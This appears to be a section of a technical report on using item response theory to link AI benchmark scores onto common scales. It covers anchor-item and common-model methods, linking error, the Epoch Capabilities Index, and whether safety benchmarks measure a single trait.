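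Characteristic-curve methods therefore compare predicted probabilities instead of parameters. Weeks (2010), in *plink*, a guide to a software package for linking, sets out the two main ones. Let P_j(θ) be the curve of anchor j from the Y calibration, and let P*_j(θ) be its curve from the X calibration after conversion, with discrimination a / A and difficulty Ab + B. The analyst picks a series of points θ_k along the Y scale and gives each a weight w_k. Apart from a scaling factor that doesn't affect the answer, Haebara's method finds the A and B that minimise

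Σ_k w_k Σ_j [P_j(θ_k) − P*_j(θ_k)]²

and the Stocking–Lord method finds those that minimise

Σ_k w_k [Σ_j P_j(θ_k) − Σ_j P*_j(θ_k)]²

Haebara's loss adds up the squared gaps between the two curves of each anchor. The Stocking–Lord loss first sums the curves over the anchors, which gives the expected number of passes, and then squares the gap between the two totals. Suppose at some θ one converted anchor is 10 percentage points too easy and another is 10 points too hard. The errors cancel in the Stocking–Lord loss, but each adds 0.01 to Haebara's. Neither loss has a simple formula for its minimum, so a computer searches for it, often starting from the mean/mean values.

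*Information-weighted and normal density-weighted Haebara linking*, a simulation study, found that weighting points on the scale by a normal curve gave better results than weighting them equally. A normal curve puts most weight near the middle of the scale, where the estimates are most precise. This is a drawback for safety benchmarks, because the models of most interest may be at the ends.

Both losses as written here compare the curves only on the Y scale and treat the Y parameters as error-free, so the link may fail the symmetry requirement for equating. As Weeks explains, Haebara proposed adding a second sum that makes the same comparison on the X scale. Software offers this symmetric version for both methods.

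Briggs repeats the usual textbook advice to prefer the curve methods when the two tests are calibrated separately, because these methods give results that vary less from sample to sample. Mean/sigma and mean/mean are still useful quick checks, and a large disagreement between them is a sign that some anchors have unstable estimates.

### Calibrating both tests in one model

An analyst who has the response data, and not just the published item parameters, may not need to calculate A and B. In concurrent calibration, the analyst combines the two response matrices into one, with a single column for each anchor and blanks where a group did not take an item. The software then analyzes both groups' responses together, estimating one difficulty and one discrimination for each anchor. It fixes the first group's mean and standard deviation at 0 and 1 and estimates the second group's. In Briggs's example,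 this puts all 30 distinct items on one scale.

Fixed-parameter calibration does the same in two stages. The analyst calibrates X first, then calibrates Y with the anchors' parameters fixed at their values from X. The second stage estimates the parameters of Y's remaining items and the second group's mean and standard deviation, given those fixed values. This converts Y to X's scale, the opposite direction from the three-anchor example.

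Concurrent calibration makes good use of all the data, but it changes the scale whenever someone adds responses. Thompson points out in *The 3 approaches for IRT equating* that a testing organisation that has already reported last year's scores can't switch to a new scale. It has to fix the anchors or convert the new scores. A leaderboard with published trait estimates would be in the same position. But fixing the anchors carries any error in their first estimates into every later calibration.

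If the developers of both benchmarks release item parameters but no responses, an analyst can link the two separate calibrations by a curve method, mean/sigma or mean/mean. Concurrent calibration needs the responses to both tests, and fixed-parameter calibration needs the responses to the second. Separate calibration also gives two independent estimates for each anchor, so an analyst can see where they disagree. Concurrent calibration forces the two estimates to be equal, so an analyst has to test for disagreement to find it.

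Some projects combine the approaches. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting* put ten health questionnaires on one scale, mostly by concurrent calibration. It added items from one further set of questions through a Stocking–Lord link, with a shared questionnaire as the anchor. Before the conversion, the same raw score on the anchor corresponded to noticeably different trait levels in the two calibrations, and afterwards the difference almost disappeared. This is limited evidence for the link, because the Stocking–Lord method chooses its two constants to make the anchor's curve of expected score against trait level match across calibrations. The result shows that two constants were enough to align the anchor, but not that the other questions measure the same thing.

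### Using models that took both tests

Two safety benchmarks may have no prompts in common, but many models could take both. Linking benchmarks through these shared models is a common-model design, which educational testing calls common-person linking. The formulas are those of the mean/sigma method, with the shared models' traits in place of the anchors' difficulties:

A = σ(θ_Y) / σ(θ_X)

B = μ(θ_Y) − Aμ(θ_X)

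*Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* (Uto and Aramaki, 2024) gives the same formulas for essay tests in which different groups of raters mark some of the same candidates. Suppose two models have θ = 0.5 and θ = 1.5 on X, and 0.9 and 1.7 on Y. The gap between them is 1 on X and 0.8 on Y, so A = 0.8. The first model's values then give B = 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The three anchor items produced the same constants.

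Van der Linden and Barrett show that one shared item or two shared test-takers are enough, in theory, to find A and B. An item has two parameters, discrimination and difficulty. Its discriminations on the two scales give A, and its difficulties then give B. A test-taker has only one parameter, θ, and a single pair of θ values fits infinitely many combinations of A and B, so a second test-taker is needed.

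These minimums assume the parameters are known exactly. Estimated traits contain error, which usually makes them more spread out than the true ones. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 on both scales, and independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on X, a long benchmark, and 0.5 on Y, a short one. The estimates will have standard deviations of about 1.02 and 1.12, so A will be 1.10 when it should be 1. Some Bayesian estimates are instead less spread out than the true traits, because they pull uncertain values towards the average. Either way, a difference in reliability between the benchmarks can look like a difference in units.

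A more serious problem is that these formulas, like those of ordinary equating, give an answer even when the two tests measure different things. For example, three models might have θ = −1, 0 and 1 on a benchmark of harmful requests and, in the same order, 1, 0 and −1 on an over-refusal benchmark. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so A = 1 and B = 0. This link converts θ = 1 on the first benchmark to θ = 1 on the second, but the model with θ = 1 on the first has θ = −1 on the second.

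The common-model design at least produces the data that expose this failure, since anyone can plot one set of traits against the other. Anchor items provide a weaker check. Even if the anchors behave the same way in both calibrations, so that their parameters can share a scale, the rest of X may depend on a different trait from the rest of Y. A and B can't show whether the tests measure the same trait, which is a separate empirical question.

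### When an anchor has changed

If developers had since trained their models on the third of the three anchors, it would be easy for the newer models in the Y panel, though it was hard for the models that took X earlier. Its difficulty on Y would fall from 1.3 to −0.5. The anchors' difficulties on Y would then have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.53, so mean/sigma would give A = 0.53 and B = −0.1. The model with θ = 1.5 on X would convert to about 0.69 instead of 1.7.

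The older model's θ is now a full unit lower, although the model has not changed. A newer model with θ = 1.2 on Y now ranks above it, but would have ranked below it with the correct link. Training on one anchor has therefore made the older models look less safe by comparison, even on prompts that nobody trained on.

Mean/mean does better if the discriminations are unchanged, because A stays at 0.8. But B still falls to −0.1, and the model's ability converts to 1.1. The error comes from the third anchor. Calculated separately for each anchor, b_Y − 0.8b_X gives B = 0.5 for the first two and −1.3 for the third. The mean of the three values is −0.1, while the median is 0.5, the correct value.

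Robust linking methods build on this idea. Squared error gives large misfits a lot of influence, so the third anchor pulls the whole link towards it. Absolute error is more robust because it behaves like the median. The loss x² / (x² + ε) is more robust still, where x is an anchor's misfit and ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.96 for a misfit of 0.5 and 0.997 for a misfit of 1.8, so moving the link towards an anchor that clearly doesn't fit barely reduces the loss.

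*Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning* (Engels, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) tested how much these choices matter by simulating two rounds of a test with 20 or 40 items and 500 to 2,500 people per round. The true average rose by 1.0 between rounds, while up to 30% of the items became easier or harder for reasons unrelated to ability. When no items changed, concurrent and fixed-parameter calibration were both accurate. When 30% became easier by one unit, concurrent calibration overstated the rise by up to 0.28 and fixed-parameter calibration by up to 0.21. Larger samples did not help, because both methods assume that no anchor has changed.

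Separate calibration did not by itself protect against item drift. Haberman linking, a regression-based relative of the mean/mean method, had an error of up to 0.31 with squared loss. With the most robust loss, its error was close to zero when items changed by a full unit and no more than 0.05 when they changed by half a unit. Haebara's method with squared loss had errors of up to 0.15. The most accurate approach overall was a joint calibration that lets any item drift but penalises each drift.

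Robust methods lose some precision. With 20 items, 500 people per round and no changed items, the typical error of the most robust Haberman version was 48% larger than with concurrent calibration. The gap was smaller in larger samples, but even 500 is more than the number of language models in any study described so far. All these methods also assume that most anchors have stayed the same. If every anchor became easier by the same amount, the responses would look the same as those of a more able group, and no choice of loss function would make the two cases distinguishable.

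### Linking error

A and B are estimates, and another set of anchors or another panel would have given different ones. Linking error is the resulting uncertainty in a converted score. It adds to the ordinary uncertainty in estimating a model's trait from the test it took.

The error depends on how precisely each anchor's parameters are known. In the simulation by van der Linden and Barrett, each of the 20 shared items gave a separate estimate of A and B. The standard error of B was 0.045 for the best item and 0.81 for the worst, which had low discrimination. When they averaged the estimates and gave the precise ones more weight, the standard error of B was 0.023, compared with 0.078 for mean/mean and 0.084 for mean/sigma. For A, the standard errors were 0.026, 0.027 and 0.118, in the same order.

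An error in A matters more the further a model's θ is from zero, because A multiplies θ. If the errors in A and B were independent, the mean/sigma figures would give a standard error of 0.08 for a model at θ = 0 and 0.25 for one at θ = 2. The safest and least safe models would therefore have the least certain converted scores. Linking benchmarks in a chain adds a new error at every step.

To estimate linking error by resampling, an analyst draws models at random with replacement from each panel to form new panels of the same size. In a common-model design, each shared model must enter both new panels together. The analyst recalibrates both tests, draws a new set of anchors in the same way, and computes A, B and the converted scores. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of a model's converted scores is the standard error of its converted score. The analyst needs to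 resample the anchors as well as the models. Moses notes that standard errors of equating usually account for the choice of test-takers but treat the items as fixed, so they leave out variation from the choice of anchors.

With only three anchors, leaving out one at a time is a simple substitute for random draws. The table shows the results for the example, using mean/sigma.

| Anchors used | A | B | θ = 1.5 on X becomes |
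|---|---|---|---|
| All three, before the change | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| All three, after the change | 0.53 | −0.10 | 0.69 |
| After the change, without the third | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| After the change, without the second | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| After the change, without the first | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

Before the change, leaving out any one anchor would not have affected the converted score, because all three lay on the same line. Afterwards, the score ranges from −0.25 to 1.70 depending on which one is left out, and the usual formula for this procedure gives a standard error of about 1.1. That is larger than the gap between most models worth comparing. The last row also shows a weakness of mean/sigma. The second and third anchors have swapped their order of difficulty between X and Y, yet the method gives A = 1, the same value it would give without the swap, because a standard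 deviation does not depend on order.

Linking error affects all the converted scores together, so analysts can't treat it as independent noise in each score. Two models that both took X keep their order whatever A and B are, and B doesn't affect the gap between them. A comparison between a model that took X and one that took Y depends on both constants. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) accounts for this by repeating the link for each of many plausible sets of item parameters, and warns that treating linking error as independent of other errors misstates the uncertainty of later comparisons.

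Resampling can't detect an error that all the anchors share. If training had made all three anchors easier by 0.5 on Y, their difficulties would be −0.8, 0 and 0.8. Leaving out any one of them would still give A = 0.8 and B = 0, so the estimated linking error would be zero even though every converted score would be 0.5 too low.

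## What happened when capability benchmarks were linked?

Capability benchmarks test skills such as mathematics, programming and commonsense reasoning. Several projects have used item response theory to shorten them, so that a small set of questions can predict a model's score on thousands. tinyBenchmarks (2024) selected about 100 questions from each benchmark, and metabench (2025) kept an average of 143. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models and then picked each question to suit the model under test, as adaptive computer tests do for people. They also tried a single scale for all six benchmarks, but separate scales worked better. Separate scales are enough for shortening benchmarks, but linking them requires a common scale.

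### One curve for each benchmark

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a common scale for 38 benchmarks and 179 models. Many benchmarks have no public results for individual questions, so the researchers treated each benchmark as one large item and modelled its overall score with a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The equation is the two-parameter curve again, with C in place of θ, D in place of b and α in place of a. The left-hand side is now the average score over many questions instead of the probability of passing one. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

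The data contained 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Models scored on more than one benchmark connect those benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 73% on the first and 50% on the second. Its capability is one unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and equal to the second's, so the second benchmark is one unit harder. Now suppose another model took only the second benchmark and scored 73%. Its capability is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty and two units above the first's, so we would expect it to score 88% on the first. Two benchmarks with no models in common can still share the scale if a third benchmark has models in common with both.

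In real data the slopes are unknown and the scores contain errors, so Ho and colleagues had a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together gave the smallest squared error. In educational testing, this is called concurrent calibration with a common-model design. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer to ensure that the benchmarks overlapped enough. To fix the zero and the unit of the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

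Using whole benchmarks has drawbacks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count twice in the fit, without any new data. A benchmark's score also need not follow a logistic curve, even if every question in it does. For example, a benchmark could have a = 1 for every item, with b = −3 for half the items and b = 3 for the other half. Between θ = −1 and θ = 1, the average score would rise only from 45% to 55%, because models in that range pass most of the easy half and fail most of the hard half. Between θ = 1 and θ = 3, it would rise from 55% to 75%. A logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so it can't follow this pattern. SORRY-Bench may have a curve somewhat like this, since most of the models tested refused requests about sexual crimes and most gave legal advice.

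### How well the common scale fitted

The average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Ho and colleagues fitted the curves to these same scores, so the figures are weak evidence about how well the curves would predict a model's score on a benchmark it has not been tested on.

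Ho and colleagues also compared capability with the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The common scale therefore predicted the time horizon better than most single benchmarks did. Six benchmarks did better than the common scale, but each of those comparisons rested on at most 13 models. Some of the correlation probably reflects release dates, because newer models tend to do better on almost everything, so even measures of quite different skills would rise together.

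The scale's predictions also had some systematic errors. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A link between those two benchmarks would therefore depend on whose models supplied the data, which is a failure of population invariance. If only Claude models had taken both, GeoBench would look too hard compared with SWE-bench Verified, and the link would overestimate the programming ability of a Gemini model that had taken only GeoBench.

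### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, the research group where most of this team worked, maintains the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In 2026 the group replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model to get better uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The logistic equation is the same, but the new model produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope.

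Slopes vary a lot between benchmarks, so the same gain in percentage points can mean very different amounts of progress. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 index points. A model needs about 35 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

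The index now sets its zero and unit with two models instead of a benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so neither has a margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. In data published by Epoch AI, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6. It is 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5, and 17.8 points wide for LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model that scores 96.0. These three intervals are wider the further the model is from the two fixed scores. Uncertainty about the scale's unit would produce this pattern, as an error in A does, but differences in the amount of data could also contribute.

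Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The main purpose of the index is to compare models over long periods like this, since the best models soon reach the top of any single benchmark. But a score does not directly show what a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

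A single score also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only that domain's benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports general scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but software engineering scores of 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable. Which model ranks first overall therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks, much as the SAT and ACT concordance depends on the weight of mathematics in each total. The domain scores can't show whether mathematics or software engineering has improved faster over the years, because the scaling makes both rise at the general index's overall pace.

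Sources also disagree about what a gap on the index means. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. The mathematics supports the essay, because we could stretch the upper part of the scale and change the shape of the curves to match without changing any predicted score. This would keep the models in the same order but change the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

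Perfect scores cause a more practical difficulty. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI enters such scores as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a model expected to score 99.9% is 33 index points above the benchmark's difficulty, while one expected to score 99% is 22 points above it. The model's other scores limit the effect of choosing 99.9%, but Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index still depends on this choice.

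### Adding benchmarks without moving the scale

Epoch AI estimates everything together, so a model's score can shift when new data arrive, even if its own results have not changed. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (April 2026), proposed fixed-parameter calibration as a remedy. They analysed 395 models' answers to individual questions in six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They also analysed 428 models' answers to questions in MMLU, a knowledge test, treating each of its 57 subjects as a separate dataset.

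The researchers added the datasets one at a time, in random order, and chose a small group of questions, called anchors, to represent each dataset in later tests. Before choosing a dataset's anchors, they estimated its questions' parameters from a set of reference models, keeping the parameters of earlier anchors fixed. The reference models connect the datasets by answering questions from all of them. The datasets do not share any anchors, so these are not anchor items in an examination board's sense.

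To test the method, Habba and colleagues predicted other models' scores on the full datasets from their answers to the anchors alone. With 100 anchors per dataset, the average error was 2 to 3 percentage points and stayed stable as they added datasets. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the models, where 1 means identical orders.

| Method | Leaderboard, 25 anchors | Leaderboard, 100 anchors | MMLU, 25 anchors | MMLU, 100 anchors |
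|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on random questions | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Concurrent calibration | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Fixed-parameter calibration | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Keeping the old parameters fixed barely reduced accuracy, which is encouraging for any leaderboard that needs a stable scale. The advantage over a plain average of random questions was modest on the leaderboard and absent on MMLU. The experiment shows that a scale can grow without drifting much. Because each test model had also answered some questions from the dataset whose score the researchers were predicting, the results don't show that one benchmark can replace another.

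On the leaderboard, the method gave unstable results with 25 reference models and became reliable at roughly 100. On MMLU, 25 were enough, perhaps because its subjects are more alike. Choosing the anchor questions with the highest discrimination led to much larger errors than choosing a representative spread. Habba and colleagues used a multidimensional item response model, which gives each language model several traits instead of one. This means the datasets don't have to measure the same thing, but the result is a predicted score for each dataset, not a position on a single scale.

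Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used shared models to link groups of questions. Calibrating thousands of questions at once would have required too much computing, so they divided them into groups of at least 100, calibrated each group separately and aligned the results with the mean/sigma method. Conditions for a common-model design could hardly have been better, because they kept only models that had answered every question and still had more than 3,000. They also added a third parameter to the item curve:

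P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance that a very weak model passes, for instance by guessing, which might be about 0.25 on a question with four possible answers. The difficulty b is the trait level at which the chance of passing is halfway between c and 1.

Li and colleagues measured how well their curves fitted using RMSEA, where values below 0.05 count as good and values above 0.10 as poor. Their averages on five benchmarks ranged from 0.04 to 0.07. They also calculated RMSEA for the earlier projects. Metabench had a value of 0.14 on TruthfulQA, and tinyBenchmarks had values in the hundreds on all five benchmarks, which suggests that its estimation failed. Li and colleagues attribute tinyBenchmarks' misfit to estimating up to 15 traits from only 395 models.

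Before calibrating, they removed questions that more than 95% of the models answered correctly and questions whose results had little or no correlation with the total score. The remaining questions were the ones most likely to fit a single trait, so the good results don't show that the complete benchmarks would fit as well.

### Predicting a benchmark that a model has not taken

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested whether results on some tasks could predict results on others. They ran all 65 models on all 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, using the same software throughout. In each of 20 rounds, they calibrated the questions on 55 models and treated the other 10 as new. From a new model's answers to 16 questions, they could predict its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage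 points.

The study's statistical model assumes that every question partly reflects one general trait, and it uses further traits to account for the remaining variation. It predicted better than a model with one trait. Using 128 questions instead of 16 still left an error of between 5 and 6 points. Much of that error therefore probably comes from differences between the tasks, which asking more questions from the first set would not remove. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which have led the Epoch Capabilities Index since late 2024.

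Published scores have many more gaps. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, filling 10.3% of the table of models and benchmarks. Like Ho and colleagues, they fitted one curve per benchmark. They then held out whole families of related benchmarks and compared the models' ranking on the common scale with their ranking on each held-out benchmark. The average rank correlation was 0.84 among models with at least three scores on a core set of ten benchmarks, and 0.80 among those with at least one.

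Using all the available benchmarks instead of only the core ten raised both figures by about 0.035. The choice of statistical method could make a larger difference. With all the benchmarks, filling the gaps in the table with averages and then extracting the main dimension of variation gave only 0.75 and 0.65. Standardising each benchmark's scores and averaging them gave 0.83 and 0.77, while a simple linear model with one factor gave 0.85 and 0.82, slightly more than the curves. The shape of the curves was therefore not essential, and the predictions probably worked mainly because the benchmarks ranked models in similar ways. A rank correlation also shows only whether the models would be in the right order, not whether a converted score would be right.

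Lin and Lin also worried that the same benchmark might appear more than once under different names. When they added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63. But if similar benchmarks split one weight between them and a model has taken only some of them, that kind of test counts too little towards the model's score. A revised version solved this in their experiments by calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks it had taken.

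### When a new version replaces an old one

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, regressed models' scores on successor benchmarks against their scores on the original versions. A slope of 1 means that the new version shifts every model's score by the same amount. A different slope means that the unit of the scale has changed too.

METR has published two versions of its time horizon, and Costa found seven systems with results on both. Regressing the new horizons on the old ones, both on a logarithmic scale, gave a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). If one system's horizon was ten times another's on the old version, we would expect it to be about 16 times as long on the new one. Plotting old and new results together without linking them could make this difference look like a change in the pace of progress. Leaving out any one system gave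 slopes between 1.13 and 1.28, so no single result accounts for the finding, although the confidence interval only just excludes 1. Costa treats the regression as a diagnostic rather than a complete link because it ignores errors in the old scores.

The second pair was MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and six systems had scores on both. Here the slope depended on how Costa expressed the scores.

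| Scores expressed as | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds (logit) | 0.976 |
| Normal quantiles (probit) | 1.043 |
| Percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithms | 1.984 |

These slopes are consistent with each other. Suppose two models score 90% and 80% on an old test, and a new version lowers every model's log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), by 1. The new scores are 77% and 60%, so the gap is unchanged in log-odds but has grown from 10 to 17 percentage points. Log-odds are the natural scale for a logistic item response model, and on that scale the MMLU pair looks like a simple shift. But the slope's confidence interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the unit may have changed considerably. MMLU-Pro also changed the questions, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required, so even a slope of exactly 1 would not show that it measures the same thing as MMLU.

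Costa calculates that samples of this size have an 80% chance of detecting that a slope differs from 1 only if the difference is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take 23 common systems for the MMLU pair and 31 for METR's, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Choosing systems from across the whole range of old scores could change these numbers considerably. If a 10% error in the slope went undetected, a model two units from the centre of the scale would be misplaced by 0.2 units.

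Costa also recommends keeping test conditions fixed and cites the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as an example. The center has combined item response modelling with fixed agent software, token budgets and cost measurements. Such controls make an analyst less likely to mistake a larger budget for an easier benchmark or a more capable model.

### Conditions that may not hold for safety

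These links worked as well as they did because scores on most capability benchmarks are correlated. A model that is better at mathematics is usually also better at science and programming, even though the skills differ. Krumdick and colleagues cite several earlier analyses that found the same pattern. Safety benchmark scores may not be correlated in this way. Refusal has opposite effects on SORRY-Bench and XSTest scores, which suggests they are not.

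The current version of the Epoch Capabilities Index allows only positive slopes. Suppose an analyst used the same method on nine benchmarks of harmful requests and one over-refusal benchmark, and the models that refused harmful requests most often also refused harmless ones most often. The over-refusal benchmark would need a negative slope, but the method would set its slope close to zero, leaving it with almost no influence. A model that refused everything would then rank first. Li and colleagues' question filter would similarly discard the over-refusal items, because they would correlate negatively with the total. In both cases the remaining data could fit a single trait very well.

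Capability benchmarks also have agreed right answers. Two mathematics tests may differ in difficulty, but the same problem has the same correct answer on both. Among safety benchmarks, SORRY-Bench counts unqualified legal advice as a failure, whereas another benchmark could reasonably count it as helpful. If a model began giving such advice, its score would fall on the first benchmark and rise on the second. Shifting and stretching a scale with the constants A and B can't reconcile two scoring rules that reward opposite behaviour.

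Finally, linking requires scores that spread the models out. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. If a refusal counts as a pass, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 both scored above 90% on SORRY-Bench, so that benchmark would not count towards the four for either model. A model that scored above 90% on every safety benchmark would not qualify for an index with this rule. If an analyst dropped the rule to include it, its position would depend heavily on the number they substituted for 100%.

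## Do safety benchmarks measure one trait or several?

Two safety benchmarks can be linked, as capability benchmarks were, only if the items within each benchmark measure one trait and both benchmarks measure the same trait. If a benchmark's items measure several traits, its score has no single θ to convert. By late 2026, researchers had fitted item response models to more than a dozen safety benchmarks, enough to check both conditions.

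### A separate scale for each benchmark

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model separately to six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Content | Models | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Harmful requests in 314 risk categories | 82 | 5,694 |
| Anthropic Red Team | People's attempts to elicit harmful answers | 77 | 1,000 |
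| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 77 | 400 |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions about safety | 29 | 11,435 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Harmful requests in five areas | 77 | 100 |
| WMDP (biology) | Multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge | 29 | 1,273 |

The researchers ran the two multiple-choice benchmarks themselves. For the other four, they used responses from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that uses language models as judges, and counted a response as a pass only if it received the highest safety rating. On WMDP, a wrong answer counts as a pass because a correct one shows knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

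The fits matched the raw scores closely. On all six benchmarks, the rank correlation between θ and the share of safe responses was at least 0.97, and the typical gap between an item's predicted and actual pass rate was under 0.04.

Neither figure tests whether a benchmark measures one trait. If all items had the same discrimination, any two models with the same number of passes would get the same θ, whichever items they had passed. Rankings by θ and by number of passes would then agree perfectly, even if half the benchmark tested refusal and the other half arithmetic. In the two-parameter model, θ depends on a weighted count of passes, so a close match between the rankings shows mainly that the weights barely change the order. The software can also make the average pass rate come out right by adjusting each item's difficulty. Spagliardi and colleagues describe the pass-rate comparison as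 a check on the fitting and not a test on new data, and they acknowledge that safety might not be a single trait.

### What θ means near a perfect score

On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models had a safety score above 0.95, but their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that θ still separates models after the raw score has saturated. They give the example of two models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999, which look about equally safe but are nearly five units apart on θ. On 1,000 items, however, these scores mean 43 failures and 1 failure, so the raw counts already show a large difference, which the curve magnifies.

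How much of the stretching to believe depends on how many items are informative for models this safe. An item contributes a²P(1 − P) to what statisticians call the information about θ. With a = 1, an item that a model passes half the time contributes 0.25, and one that it passes 99.9% of the time contributes 0.001. It would take about 250 such easy items to tell us as much as one well-matched item. The standard error of θ is approximately

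SE = 1 / √(1 + Σ a²P(1 − P))

where the sum runs over the items. The 1 comes from a prior, an assumption built into the estimate that traits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without it, a model with no failures would have an infinite θ.

The paper gives this formula but no standard errors for the 67 models. To see roughly what to expect, suppose a simplified benchmark has 1,000 items, all with a = 1 and b = −2, and we estimate θ with the same prior.

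| Failures | Safety score | θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.957 | 1.08 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.980 | 1.80 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 2.84 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 3.42 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 3.62 | 0.47 |

The models with 43 failures and 1 failure are 2.3 units apart, about five times the standard error of the difference. The models with 5 failures and 1 failure are 0.6 units apart, and the standard error of that difference is also about 0.6, so we can't tell which is safer. The real items differ in difficulty and discrimination, which is why the real range of θ can be twice as wide. But the safest models must also be hard to tell apart on the real scale, because a handful of failures determines each one's place. The broad division among the 67 models is probably genuine, but the order of the safest ones is mostly noise.

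Even these standard errors are too small, because the formula treats the item parameters as known. Most models in this panel pass almost everything, so the data provide little information about which items are hard. The units are also hard to interpret, because the prior assumes a mean θ of 0 but more than five sixths of the panel has a θ of 1.19 or higher. A gap of five units is therefore probably not five standard deviations of any real group of models. In a common-model design, such extreme and imprecise θ values would strongly influence the constant A.

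### Several traits in one benchmark

To test whether one trait is enough, an analyst can fit a model with more than one and see whether it predicts better. In a multidimensional item response model with two traits, the chance of passing an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Each item now has a discrimination for each trait, and d sets how easy it is. If one model has θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1 and another has the values swapped, both pass an item with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = 0 half the time. On an item with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and d = 0, the first model passes 73% of the time and the second 27%. A single θ per model could not describe both items, because the two models would need equal values for the first item and different values for the second.

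More traits also make linking harder. With one trait, two calibrations can differ only in unit and zero point. With two traits, an analyst could replace θ₁ and θ₂ with two different weighted sums of them, adjust the discriminations to match, and predict exactly the same responses. Converting one calibration to the other then takes six constants, four for the weights and two for the zero points.

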